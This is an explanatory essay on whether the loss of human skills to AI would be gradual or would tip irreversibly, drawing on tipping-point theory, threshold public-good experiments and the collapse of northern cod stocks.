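# Tipping thresholds and gradual erosion in the loss of human competence to AI

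## What competence a society can lose, and what gradual and sudden loss mean

Societal competence is what a society can do without artificial intelligence (AI): how many practitioners it has, how skilled they are, and whether they can train successors. A practitioner is a person who can do work such as reading X-rays, drafting contracts or writing software to a professional standard without AI. As people hand more of this work to AI, fewer of them may remain able to do it alone. The loss could be steady, and a society could stop it and rebuild at any point. Or it could be slow for years and then accelerate on its own once too few practitioners remain. The two patterns can look alike early on, but they leave very different amounts of time to reverse the loss.

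Competence is a stock, a quantity that rises with inflows and falls with outflows. The inflows are training and practice, and the outflows are retirement, departures and disuse. Employers can also shrink the stock without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people retire.

### Headcount, skill and succession

The number of practitioners is the easiest part of a society's competence to measure, but it can mislead because unaided skill, the quality of a person's work when AI is not available, can fall while everyone keeps their job. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* reports a 2025 study of endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. Without the AI, their detection rate for precancerous lesions dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%, a loss of about a fifth. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, treats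 each person's skill as a separate stock that grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI.

The capacity to train successors can shrink while both of the other parts look healthy. Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara told Communications of the ACM that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, but that the same systems can harm younger workers, who learn by working with experts. A firm where this happens still has as many good engineers as before, so it doesn't discover the loss until they retire.

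These losses also differ in how easily people can undo them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss, through disuse, of a skill the learner once had. In principle, the remedy is simply to bring back the practice that AI displaced. The paper also describes deskilling as easy to detect, because earlier assessments recorded the competence. A person who never learned the skill has no earlier score to compare and no earlier practice to resume, and needs someone else to teach it.

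Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University is more pessimistic about detection, and expects deskilling and its consequences to be "visible only in hindsight". The two views are compatible, because testing people without AI would reveal a drop in unaided skill, but an employer whose staff always have AI has little reason to run such a test.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis and the reply to it

How a society loses competence matters to the gradual disempowerment thesis, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025 and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarises in *Gradual disempowerment*. According to the summary, economies and governments serve human interests roughly well, partly because they depend on human labour and thinking. AI systems may outcompete people for key roles, and institutions will then have less reason to serve people. The problem can spread from an economy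 to a government, for example, until people have lost their influence, perhaps permanently. This can happen without any AI scheming, because leaders adopt AI when it brings them success and their competitors follow. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Competence matters here because a society that wanted to take the work back would need people able to do it.

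The natural reply is that slow harm leaves time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the thesis, draws a contrast with AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups, where it may be too late to respond once the danger is apparent. Gradual disempowerment would unfold in view. People would understand it much better as it went on, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond, so the notes suggest putting off work on the problem. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects from sociology that the gradual scenarios contain only feedbacks that make matters worse. They leave out the reflection and organised resistance that could slow a trend or turn it round. (Jedlička's own list of missing mechanisms includes lock-in, which would often work the other way.)

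Both objections hold only if the measures people would take on noticing the loss would still work by then. Whether they would depends on how a society's stock of competence declines.

### Linear and proportional depletion

Take a profession of 1,000 practitioners with careers of 25 years, spread evenly by age. Forty retire each year and forty join, so the number holds. Then employers halve the intake to twenty. The profession now loses 20 people a year, which leaves 800 after ten years and 500 after 25. This is linear depletion, the loss of a fixed amount per year, whatever the amount that remains:

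N(t) = 1,000 − 20t

By year 25 in the example, the last of the large cohorts has retired and retirements drop to twenty a year, so an intake of twenty a year holds the number at 500. The number would reach zero after 50 years, as the formula implies, only if employers stopped hiring altogether at year 25.

Proportional depletion takes a fixed share instead. At 2% a year,

N(t) = 1,000 × 0.98^t

so the first year costs the same 20 people and every later year costs fewer. A profession declines like this when training and departures both scale with its size, for example if every 100 practitioners lose four colleagues a year and train two.

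| Year | Losing 20 people a year | Losing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 800 | 817 |
| 25 | 500 | 603 |
| 40 | 200 | 446 |
| 50 | 0 | 364 |

After ten years the two professions differ by 17 people, which a rough census could miss. After 50 years one has 364 members and the other has none.

Neither pattern involves tipping. If, from year 10, either profession trains 20 more people a year than it loses, it is back at 1,000 within ten years. In the linear case, 20 departures are 2% of the profession at the start and 10% in year 40, which looks like acceleration in a chart of percentages even though the number leaving each year stays the same. In a runaway decline, the shrinking of the stock itself worsens the balance of training and departures, as in some models of collapsing fisheries.

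### Four questions inside the word "tipping"

Writers use "tipping point" to mean several things. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, analysed 71 publications and found 23 distinct features in their definitions, which they reduced to four: multiple stable states, abruptness, feedbacks and limited reversibility. None of the social-science papers in the set used the mathematics of tipping, so a writer who says that a society will tip may be using the word only as a metaphor. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, start from a small change in a system's parameters that significantly changes its properties, and treat abruptness and irreversibility as features that authors often add. For competence, it helps to ask four questions separately.

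**Does the benefit stop at some level?** One definition that Milkoreit and colleagues quote puts the tipping point where an indicator passes "from an acceptable to an unacceptable condition". This describes the benefit people get from the stock of competence, but leaves open whether the stock will keep falling. Economists study the extreme case as a threshold public good, a shared benefit that people receive only if contributions reach a minimum.

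**Does the loss reinforce itself?** In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) treat self-reinforcement as central to the definition of a tipping point. They propose using the term for any case in which positive feedback, which amplifies a change, drives a system at an accelerating pace into a new state. Their example is Lake Veluwemeer in the Netherlands. Nutrients flowing into the lake clouded the water, and underwater plants lost light and died back, which made the water cloudier still. In the late 1960s this feedback drove the lake into a murky state from which recovery was very difficult.

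The strength of the feedback matters as much as its presence. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, expresses this strength as a gain, g, meaning that each unit of change causes g further units in the next round. Suppose ten practitioners leave, and the profession loses some training places as a result. With a gain of 0.5, the next losses are 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20, so the feedback doubles the original loss and then dies out. With a gain of 1.2, the losses are 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) cautions that only a small subset of amplifying loops gets strong enough to sustain itself, and that even those stop at some limit, as an epidemic does when most people have caught the disease. To tell whether a loss of experts will sustain itself by reducing the number of trainees,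 we therefore have to estimate the gain.

**Does restoring the old conditions restore the stock?** Abrams and colleagues call a change a tipping point only if it involves feedback, a threshold and persistence, meaning that the system doesn't recover by itself. A collapsed power grid, for example, stays down until crews repair it. Similarly, a profession that has lost competence may not regain it when AI use is cut back to an earlier level, but may do so if someone pays for new schools and teachers.

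**A sudden change need not be fast in calendar time.** The collapse of an ice sheet is abrupt compared with the time the ice took to form, but it still takes millennia. Smartphones spread with strong network effects and lock-in, but without the sharp threshold that Abrams and colleagues look for. Speed can also cause failure. In rate-induced tipping, a system fails because conditions change faster than it can adapt. It would have survived the same pressure if that pressure had built up slowly.

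Four invented cases pull the answers apart. Each gives the worrying answer to one question only.

| Case | Benefit stops at some level? | Loss feeds itself? | Old conditions restore the stock? | Fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital goes from eight surgeons to four over twenty years; night cover needs five | Yes, night surgery ends | No | Yes, as recruits fill the old posts | No |
| In a translation service, every two departures over the years cost one trainee place | No, output shrinks in step | Yes, with a gain of 0.5 | Yes, trainees return with the work | No |
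| A craft loses one maker a year until none is left | No, output shrinks maker by maker | No | No, nobody remains to teach | No |
| A bank lays off 200 of its 1,000 programmers in a month | No, it delivers a fifth less | No | Yes, it can rehire them | Yes |

The craft's decline is linear and anyone can see it coming, but its loss is still final. This is a problem for the argument that slow harm leaves time to respond. Abrams and colleagues say that gradual transitions offer more opportunities for course correction, but they are describing gradual transitions with low persistence. People who make the argument show that the harm is gradual but only assume that its persistence is low.

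### Stable states, bistability and hysteresis

A system in a stable state returns to it after a small push, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. An unstable state is like a ball balanced on a hilltop, where it can rest until any push sends it down one side or the other. Bistability means that a system has two stable states under the same outside conditions, like two valleys with a hill between them, and which state it is in depends on its history.

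Van Nes and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of overgrazing, in which vegetation grows towards a ceiling of 10 units while animals eat it. At a grazing pressure of 2.1, the pasture can settle in either of two stable states, a lush one with about 7.1 units of vegetation or a bare one with about 0.6. The unstable state lies between them, at about 2.3 units.

The lush pasture can be lost in two ways. A fire or a hard winter may cut the vegetation below 2.3 units, after which it declines to 0.6 even though the herd hasn't changed. The critical number is 2.3, the size below which decline continues unless conditions become better than they were before. The herd may also grow until, at a pressure of about 2.6, the lush state ceases to exist and the vegetation collapses whatever its size. That value of the outside pressure is the tipping point in the strict sense. *Regime shifts and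 transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) notes that people often treat thresholds and tipping points as interchangeable, but it makes the same distinction, defining a threshold as the boundary between two basins and a tipping point as a critical value of the conditions. For a profession, a wave of early retirements would be like the hard winter, and a growing share of work going to AI would be like the growing herd.

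After the collapse, returning the herd to its old size does not bring the vegetation back, because the bare state is also stable at 2.1. The vegetation recovers only once the pressure drops below about 1.8. This is hysteresis, in which the pressure must fall further to undo a change than it rose to cause it. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) calls it a defining signature of bistable systems and a central challenge for ecological restoration. Water shows a mild form of it, since it can stay liquid below 0 °C, while ice melts at 0 °C.

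Some recent models give human skill the same structure. In Lambiotte's model, two populations with equal AI use and equal average skill can end in opposite states, depending on who holds the skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a threshold of reliance on AI beyond which the loss of capability reinforces itself and becomes irreversible. Both results depend on assumptions about how people learn, forget and choose, so a real profession may or may not have two stable states.

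If it does, its slowness leaves some time to act. Abrams and colleagues point out that a slow system can overshoot a tipping point for a while without a lasting shift. Suppose the grazing pressure jumps to 2.7 and the pasture begins to thin. If the farmer brings it back to 2.1 while more than about 2.3 units of vegetation remain, the grass returns to 7.1. At 2.2 units, 2.1 is no longer low enough, and the farmer has to bring the pressure below about 2.07. That limit keeps falling as the vegetation thins, to about 1.8 by the time the pasture is nearly bare. A profession with 25-year careers empties slowly, so the smaller correction could still work for years after conditions have passed the tipping point.

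## When a shared benefit needs a minimum number of contributors

Since the 1980s, economists have studied threshold public goods, which are shared benefits that need a minimum number of contributors. One example is the night surgery that stops when a hospital has fewer than five surgeons. Economists' own examples include petitions, lawsuits and climate treaties. Their models help explain how much of a service survives as practitioners leave, and when someone who values the service has a reason to keep up the skill behind it.

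### Linear, threshold and best-shot goods

In a linear public good, every contribution adds the same benefit. Each of n people can contribute an amount c, and each contribution gives everyone, including the contributor, a benefit b. A self-interested person contributes if b is greater than c, whatever the others do. The group gains from each contribution if nb is greater than c. When c lies between b and nb, everyone would be better off if all contributed, but no individual gains by contributing.

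Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed public goods that require a minimum number of contributors. Each person in a group of n contributes either a fixed amount c or nothing. If at least k people contribute, everyone in the group receives a benefit v. If fewer than k contribute, nobody receives anything.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two further rules. Under the best-shot rule, the community's benefit depends only on the largest single contribution, so one master is enough. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends only on the smallest.

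Translation is close to linear, since losing one translator in ten leaves about a tenth of the work undone. Night surgery and air traffic control need a minimum crew. Best-shot competences produce something that other people can copy. For example, an engineer who finds the flaw in a bridge design has found it for every bridge built from that design. A sterile operating theatre is closer to the weakest-link type, because one careless person can infect the patient. The same profession can contain several types, since one gifted surgeon may be enough to devise an operation, but a hospital needs five surgeons to offer it every night.

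Best-shot competences look safe because a society can lose nearly all its masters and still have what it needs. But free riding, or enjoying a benefit that others provide, is also most tempting here, because anyone capable of becoming the one master has good reason to hope that somebody else will. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argued that free riding should be greatest under best shot and least under weakest link, and their experiments strongly confirmed it.

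### A service that needs twelve people

Suppose a service needs at least 12 practitioners present to run, and each is available 80% of the time, independently of the others. With 20 practitioners on staff, the service runs 99% of the time. With 15 it runs 65% of the time, and with 12 only 7%. The table compares this service with a linear service and a best-shot service that have the same staff.

| On the books | Linear: output compared with 20 | Threshold: time with at least 12 present | Best shot: time with at least one present |
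|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 18 | 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 75% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 60% | 7% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 15% | 0% | 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 80% |

With 15 people on the roster, an average of exactly 12 are present. The service would still be closed about a third of the time, though a manager who plans by averages would think this staffing enough.

If the service loses one practitioner a year, which is linear depletion, its running time falls from 99% to 89% over the first three years and from 89% to 7% over the next five. No departure causes another, and the headcount would show this, but someone who saw only the running time might conclude that the decline was causing further decline.

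The drop is gentler if absences coincide, as they do in a flu epidemic. In the extreme case where everybody is away on the same days, the service runs 80% of the time whether it has 20, 15 or 12 people.

### The chance of being decisive

Whether someone gains by contributing to a threshold good depends on what the others do. McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, separates three cases. If too few others contribute, one more contribution is a lost cause. If enough others already do, it is redundant. It changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 others contribute, so a person who cares only about their own payoff contributes when

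(chance of being decisive) × v > c

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, write the chance out for the case in which each of the others contributes with the same probability p:

chance of being decisive = C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 contributors from the n − 1 other people, and the remaining terms give the probability that only those people contribute. With four people and a threshold of two, the chance that exactly one of the other three contributes peaks at 44%, when each of them contributes a third of the time. If contributing means giving up more than 44% of the benefit's value, it is never worth it in a group where everyone behaves alike.

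If k is more than one and nobody else contributes, one person's contribution has no chance of producing the benefit. "Nobody contributes" is therefore always an equilibrium, a situation in which no one gains by changing course alone. Larger groups do worse. In one example from Nöldeke and Peña, at least six people must contribute, and the cost of contributing is a fifth of the benefit. Groups of up to 22 also have an equilibrium in which they sometimes succeed, but in larger groups, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes.

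That result assumes that people cannot divide up the roles. If they can, the prospects are much better, because Palfrey and Rosenthal show that having exactly the efficient number of contributors is also an equilibrium. A list of 12 named people who keep up a skill may therefore work where an appeal to a whole profession fails. In the same model, refunding contributions when the good is not provided also raises the expected number of contributors. Refunds are easy when the contribution is money, but a surgeon who spent years training for a department that closed cannot get that time back.

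Suppose that in the 12-practitioner service, the burden of keeping up the skill equals, for each practitioner, 5% of what a service that always ran would be worth to them. With 20 practitioners, one departure lowers the running time by 1.3 percentage points, so someone can leave and be better off. With 19, a departure lowers it by 2.8 points, so another can leave. With 18, the next departure would lower it by 5.4 points, so people stay. The service settles at 18 practitioners and runs 95% of the time. If 100 people rely on it equally, a nineteenth practitioner would bring them a combined benefit more than fifty times the burden of keeping up the skill, but that practitioner's own share of the benefit would be smaller than the burden.

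### Known and uncertain thresholds in experiments

In 2008, Milinski and colleagues tested this with groups of six. Each player received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds towards a shared target of €120. If the group fell short, players lost whatever they had kept with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. An equal share of the target was €20, which left a player with €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest, so paying was clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

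Groups did better in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), which kept the €40 endowment and the €120 target. Groups that failed lost 90% of their remaining money for certain, and players could propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds. All ten groups reached the target, seven of them with exactly €120. The expected loss from failure was the same as in Milinski's 90% version, so the proposals or the certainty of the loss may explain the difference.

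*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compares linear and threshold goods in an experiment with 300 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member, or €0.50 in total, so the group gained only from the cheap chips. Without a threshold, groups gave 49 chips on average, about half of the 100 cheap ones. In the threshold version, everyone lost €15 unless the group gave at least 150 chips. Those groups gave 151 on average, and eight out of ten avoided the loss.

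The experimenters then drew the threshold at random from between 100 and 200 after the contributions were in. The average contribution dropped to 77 chips. Nine groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had reduced the probability of loss by only 7%. People still contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none, but hardly ever enough to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg had reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that uncertainty about the size of the loss does not reduce contributions in this way.

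Decisiveness explains why the location matters so much. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and pays back €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R. Buying it pays only if

15/R > 0.95

which means a range narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 500 students. Players first announced what they would give, without being bound by it.

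| Threshold lies between | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 (known) | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the 140–160 version, where the range for the threshold was ten chips wider but still centered on 150, no group had any chance.

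This result hasn't held up everywhere. Experimenters in Vienna later ran a similar game, also with groups of ten. When the threshold was known, 60% of groups reached it. When it was uncertain, groups still had an average chance of reaching it of 50% with a range of 100 to 200, and 74% with a range of 140 to 160. Expensive chips cost only €0.50 there, which moves the dividing line to about 33 chips, so the theory allows for success in the narrow range but doesn't predict it in the wide one. The most likely explanation is that the Viennese students mostly kept their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had played five practice rounds and may have learned that pledges were unreliable.

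The Vienna experiment also had a weakest-link version, in which every member had to reach the minimum. Nine in ten groups succeeded when they knew the minimum. When they didn't, the average chance of success was 15%, even though average contributions hardly changed. A few low contributors were enough to make a group fail, because nobody else could make up for them.

In theory, uncertainty about the threshold can even increase contributions. If people know that a petition needs exactly three signatures, a fourth is wasted. If it may need two, three or four, the fourth signer has a one-in-three chance of being decisive, and will sign if the benefit is worth more than three times the effort. McBride tested this with groups of five, in which each player could keep or spend one token. When the shared benefit was worth three tokens, changing the threshold from exactly three contributors to an unknown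 number from one to five lowered average contributions from 2.70 to 2.50. When it was worth six, the same change raised them from 3.44 to 3.49. Both changes were small but in the predicted direction. About 65% of decisions followed the rule of contributing only when the chance of being decisive makes it worthwhile. Players who thought themselves more likely to be decisive did contribute more often, but many contributed even when the chance was too low to justify it under the rule. The rule is therefore fairly good at predicting whether contributions will rise or fall, but poor at predicting how many people will contribute.

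### From money to skills

Nobody announces how many practitioners a society needs. The players in these games at least knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely. Dannenberg and colleagues also tested groups that didn't know the odds. They sent one student to another room to distribute 52 balls among 13 possible thresholds, from €0 to €240, without saying what the balls were for. The other players knew only that someone had done this. On average, groups that knew the threshold paid €121, groups that knew only the odds paid €101, and groups that knew neither paid €83.

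Part of that decline was sensible, since €100 was the best total for a group that knew the odds. But the groups that knew neither also became erratic, paying anything from €26 to €118, so none would have met a threshold of €120. Their first-round payments predicted their later ones, but the totals they proposed did not. If skills work the same way, an official target for how many people can work without AI will do less than a few employers who visibly pay for such practice early on.

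Skills may not work in the same way. A player in these games sees a group target on a screen and decides whether to pay towards it. A lawyer who lets AI draft every contract saves time, and probably isn't thinking about how many people in the country can still draft one alone. The experiments may therefore overestimate how much people will deliberately do to preserve a skill. They may also underestimate how many people will retain it overall, because pay, professional exams and pride in the work keep many in practice whether or not their contribution decides the outcome. In the 12-practitioner service, a wage that covered the cost of maintaining the skill would keep all 20 in practice even if none of them cared about the threshold.

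The number of practitioners then depends mostly on what employers will pay for unaided skill. A hospital that runs its own night service can see most of the benefit and employ enough surgeons. Maintaining enough practitioners is harder when many employers draw on one pool, since each can hope that the others will train people and keep them in practice. The free riders are then firms and hospitals, so the experiments with students are only indirect evidence about them.

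After each round, players also saw what everyone had paid. Colleagues who all use AI cannot see one another's unaided skill, and a rota may list 20 names when only 15 of them are practitioners. Managers would then expect the service to have a 99% chance of running if the AI failed, when the actual chance would be 65%.

### Why the benefit can return

In the threshold model, whether the service runs today depends only on how many practitioners are present today. If the number on the roster falls from 20 to 10, the service stops. If ten people come back, it runs 99% of the time again, however long it was closed. Recovery follows the same curve as decline, so the model has no hysteresis.

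The model does contain one obstacle to recovery. When ten people remain, an eleventh who returns alone bears the cost and gains nothing, and the ten have no reason to keep up their skills either. A service can therefore stay closed even though enough people could run it and would all benefit. An employer who hires ten people at once solves this, at no higher pay per person than before the closure.

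This assumes that people who left can come back as easily as before or be replaced. In a profession, some of them will have retired or lost the skill, and newcomers need teachers. A threshold in the benefit does not by itself make a loss irreversible. The danger is greater if the supply of newcomers depends on how many practitioners are left, because the profession may then have a critical number of practitioners and may fall below it while employers are still hiring.

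## When a population too small to renew itself collapses: the fishery models

Fish stocks and professions both rely on their existing adults to produce the next generation. Fisheries scientists have spent decades working out how much loss such a population can withstand, and whether it recovers when the loss stops. Applied to professions, their equations describe two kinds of decline. In one, the profession settles at a smaller size each time the pressure rises. In the other, it does the same until the pressure passes a threshold, then shrinks to nothing even if the pressure rises no further.

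### Two models of one profession

Take a profession with room for at most K = 1,000 practitioners, and let N be the number it has now. Each year AI causes a share h of them to leave, because employers cut their posts or because they stop practising and lose the skill. In the gradual model, N changes each year by

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN, with r = 0.10

The term rN(1 − N/K) stands for new recruits minus ordinary retirements. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* (Kindsvater, Mangel and colleagues, 2016) describes this logistic model as the simplest model of growth that depends on crowding. A small profession has plenty of vacancies and grows by nearly 10% a year. As N approaches K, the vacancies run out and growth stops. Kindsvater and colleagues warn against treating K as a fixed limit, because it depends on birth and death rates and can fall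 when conditions get worse.

The depensatory model adds one more bracket:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1) − hN, with r = 0.05 and A = 200

The new bracket is negative when N is below A. With fewer than 200 practitioners, the profession trains too few people to replace its retirements, even if AI causes nobody to leave. Fisheries scientists call this pattern depensation, and ecologists call it an Allee effect. Both terms mean that growth per head falls as a population gets smaller. The numbers are invented and chosen so that the two professions match when h is 4%.

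Dividing the growth term by N gives the growth per head before any losses to AI.

| Practitioners | Growth per head, gradual | Growth per head, depensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 800 | 2% | 3% |
| 700 | 3% | 3.75% |
| 600 | 4% | 4% |
| 400 | 6% | 3% |
| 300 | 7% | 1.75% |
| 200 | 8% | 0% |
| 100 | 9% | −2.25% |

A profession holds steady where its growth per head equals the exit rate, h. At h = 3%, the gradual profession settles at 700. The depensatory one can hold steady at 800 or at 400, but only 800 is stable. If it drops from 800 to 790, growth per head rises above 3% and returns it to 800. A drop from 400 to 390 pushes growth per head below 3% and the decline continues, so 400 is the critical number at that exit rate.

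At h = 4%, both professions stand at 600, but losing even a few members sends the depensatory one into decline. At 4.1%, the gradual profession settles at 590, while the depensatory one shrinks to zero because its growth per head never exceeds 4%. The depensatory profession's tipping point is therefore 4%. The gradual profession would die out only if h reached 10%.

The critical number also depends on the exit rate, h. It is 200 when h is zero, 400 at 3% and 600 at 4%, where it meets the stable state and both disappear. A depensatory profession that has fallen to 300 members recovers only if h drops below 1.75%, although it once had 800 members at 3%. This is the same hysteresis as in the overgrazed pasture. Below 200 members, the profession can't recover even at an exit rate of zero unless people join from outside.

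### A collapse that looks like a slow decline

Suppose h rises from 3% to 5% and stays there. The gradual profession is heading for 500 and the depensatory one for zero.

| Year | Gradual | Depensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 800 |
| 10 | 605 | 688 |
| 20 | 559 | 618 |
| 30 | 534 | 559 |
| 40 | 520 | 499 |
| 50 | 512 | 431 |
| 60 | 507 | 350 |
| 80 | 503 | 154 |

After 30 years, the doomed profession is still the larger of the two. Its losses have slowed from 16 people a year at the start to about six, so a planner could reasonably think it was levelling off. From year 10 to year 50 it loses between five and nine people a year, which looks much like linear depletion. The losses rise again only later, to about ten a year.

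The fall from 800 to 400 takes about 54 years, more than two full careers. Returning h to 3% would bring the profession back to 800 only if it happened before the number reached 400. Just past the tipping point, at h = 4.1%, the same fall would take about 270 years. A slow decline is therefore no evidence that a profession is still short of the tipping point, although early-warning signals in the yearly fluctuations might reveal that it has tipped.

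### A fixed quota can cause collapse without depensation

So far AI has removed a fixed share of the profession each year. Now let it remove a fixed number, Q, from the gradual profession:

dN/dt = 0.10N(1 − N/1,000) − Q

At 600 members, the profession gains 24 people a year before losses, so a loss of 24 a year holds it steady, just as a 4% exit rate did. But a fixed loss takes a larger share of a smaller profession, and 24 people are 4% of 600, 6% of 400 and 8% of 300. If a wave of early retirements takes the profession below 400, it gains fewer than 24 people a year but still loses 24, so it keeps shrinking. The fixed loss gives the profession a critical number of 400, although its growth per head before losses still rises as it gets smaller.

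This profession can grow by at most 25 people a year, which happens when it has 500 members. If Q rises from 24 to 26, the profession dies out. Steady losses had no such effect in the earlier example of linear depletion, because employers there hired the same number of trainees however many practitioners remained.

A health service that plans to cut 24 posts every year has set a quota. Setting a rate, such as 4% of posts a year, is safer because the cuts shrink with the profession. A quota is dangerous when nobody revises it. Canada also sets its cod catch in tonnes, but its scientists normally reassess the stock every year, so the minister can lower the quota when the fish decline.

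### Cod after the 1992 moratorium

The best-known collapse is that of northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador. The website Sustainable Fisheries UW reports that European factory trawlers helped push the catch to 810,000 tonnes in 1968, roughly three times the yearly average of the 1950s. By 1978 it had fallen to 138,500 tonnes. The stock partly recovered in the 1980s and then shrank by more than 90% in the early 1990s, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024). The Canadian government closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work.

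Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the department, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings came in 1985 and 1986. Offshore catches were soaring then, but inshore fishers were having some of their worst summers in a generation. The offshore catch was a poor guide to the number of cod, and a profession's output with AI may be an equally poor guide to its skill without AI.

If cod followed the gradual model, in which growth per head is highest when few fish are left, they should have multiplied quickly once fishing stopped. Instead, the spawning stock (the total weight of mature fish) kept falling until 1995. It stayed low for the rest of the decade, and much of its later growth came between 2010 and 2016. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, after being closed for 32 years.

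One possible explanation is that a small stock produces fewer young per adult. Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, tested this on a neighbouring stock, the St Pierre Bank cod south of Newfoundland. They fitted several curves to estimates of its spawning stock S and its young fish R from 1959 to 2017, including

R = R_max / (1 + (S₅₀/S)^c)

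Here R_max is the most young the stock can produce, and S₅₀ is the spawning stock that produces half as many. If c is 1, each adult leaves more surviving young as the stock shrinks, but if c is greater than 1, each adult in a small stock leaves fewer as it shrinks further. With c = 2, for example, halving a very small stock cuts the number of young to about a quarter, so each adult leaves about half as many as before.

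Perälä and colleagues added the data one year at a time. In the 1960s, before the stock had ever been small, the data could hardly distinguish the curves. After 1976 the probability of depensation passed 90%, and it soon reached 100%. They put the threshold at 86,000 to 90,000 tonnes, or 44% to 46% of the largest stock on record. That estimate fell to between 62,000 and 65,000 tonnes when they halved the upper bounds they allowed for the curves, so the evidence is stronger for depensation itself than for where it begins. The threshold marks where the curve changes shape, and a stock just below it may still grow. St Pierre Bank is also not a clean test of recovery, because Canada closed that fishery for only three years and then let catches return to 1980s levels.

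Depensation can also occur when adults die at a higher rate in a small stock. Kuparinen and Hutchings (2014), in *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*, simulated northern cod whose young survived better in a small stock, as in the standard models. They fished the simulated stock down to less than 5% of its natural maximum, then stopped all fishing. While the stock was below 20% of the maximum, they raised the rate at which adults died of natural causes. A 50% increase over the usual rate hardly delayed the recovery, but a 75% increase delayed it severely. With a 100% increase, the stock had reached only 10% to 15% of its maximum after 100 years without fishing.

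The simulation assumed the rise in deaths, so the result shows only what would follow if deaths did rise. Kuparinen and Hutchings suspected that seals were the cause, since many predators can go on eating cod even when cod are scarce. The equivalent in a profession would be the last practitioners leaving faster than their predecessors did, for example because employers close small departments.

Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, compared 19 collapsed cod stocks across the North Atlantic. Two had fully recovered, six were recovering and eleven were still depleted. The researchers fitted a cusp model, in which fishing pushes the stock down and a second factor, usually sea temperature, determines whether the stock responds smoothly or can jump between two stable states. The model passed their checks for 16 stocks, and temperature was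 a significant factor in 13 of those. North Sea cod, for example, stayed well below their earlier numbers even after fishing fell to a level the stock had once withstood.

This looks like hysteresis, but the sea had warmed, so returning to the old level of fishing did not restore the old conditions. A stock with only one stable state would also stay smaller if warming had made that state worse. Sguotti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the biological mechanism from a statistical model, and nobody can test it by experiment on a whole cod stock.

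### How rare depensation seems to be

Most fish stocks show no clear sign of depensation. Barrett and Huynh (2025), in *Limit Reference Points and Equilibrium Stock Dynamics*, report that a 1995 survey detected it in only 3 of 128 stocks. A repeat with 15 more years of data found it in 4 of 113. Researchers using newer statistical methods have since found it in five stocks, four of herring and the St Pierre Bank cod. The low counts are weak evidence that depensation is rare, because researchers can detect it only in stocks that have already become very small. Planners would face the same problem in a profession, because the clearest evidence of a critical number of practitioners would come only after the profession had fallen below it.

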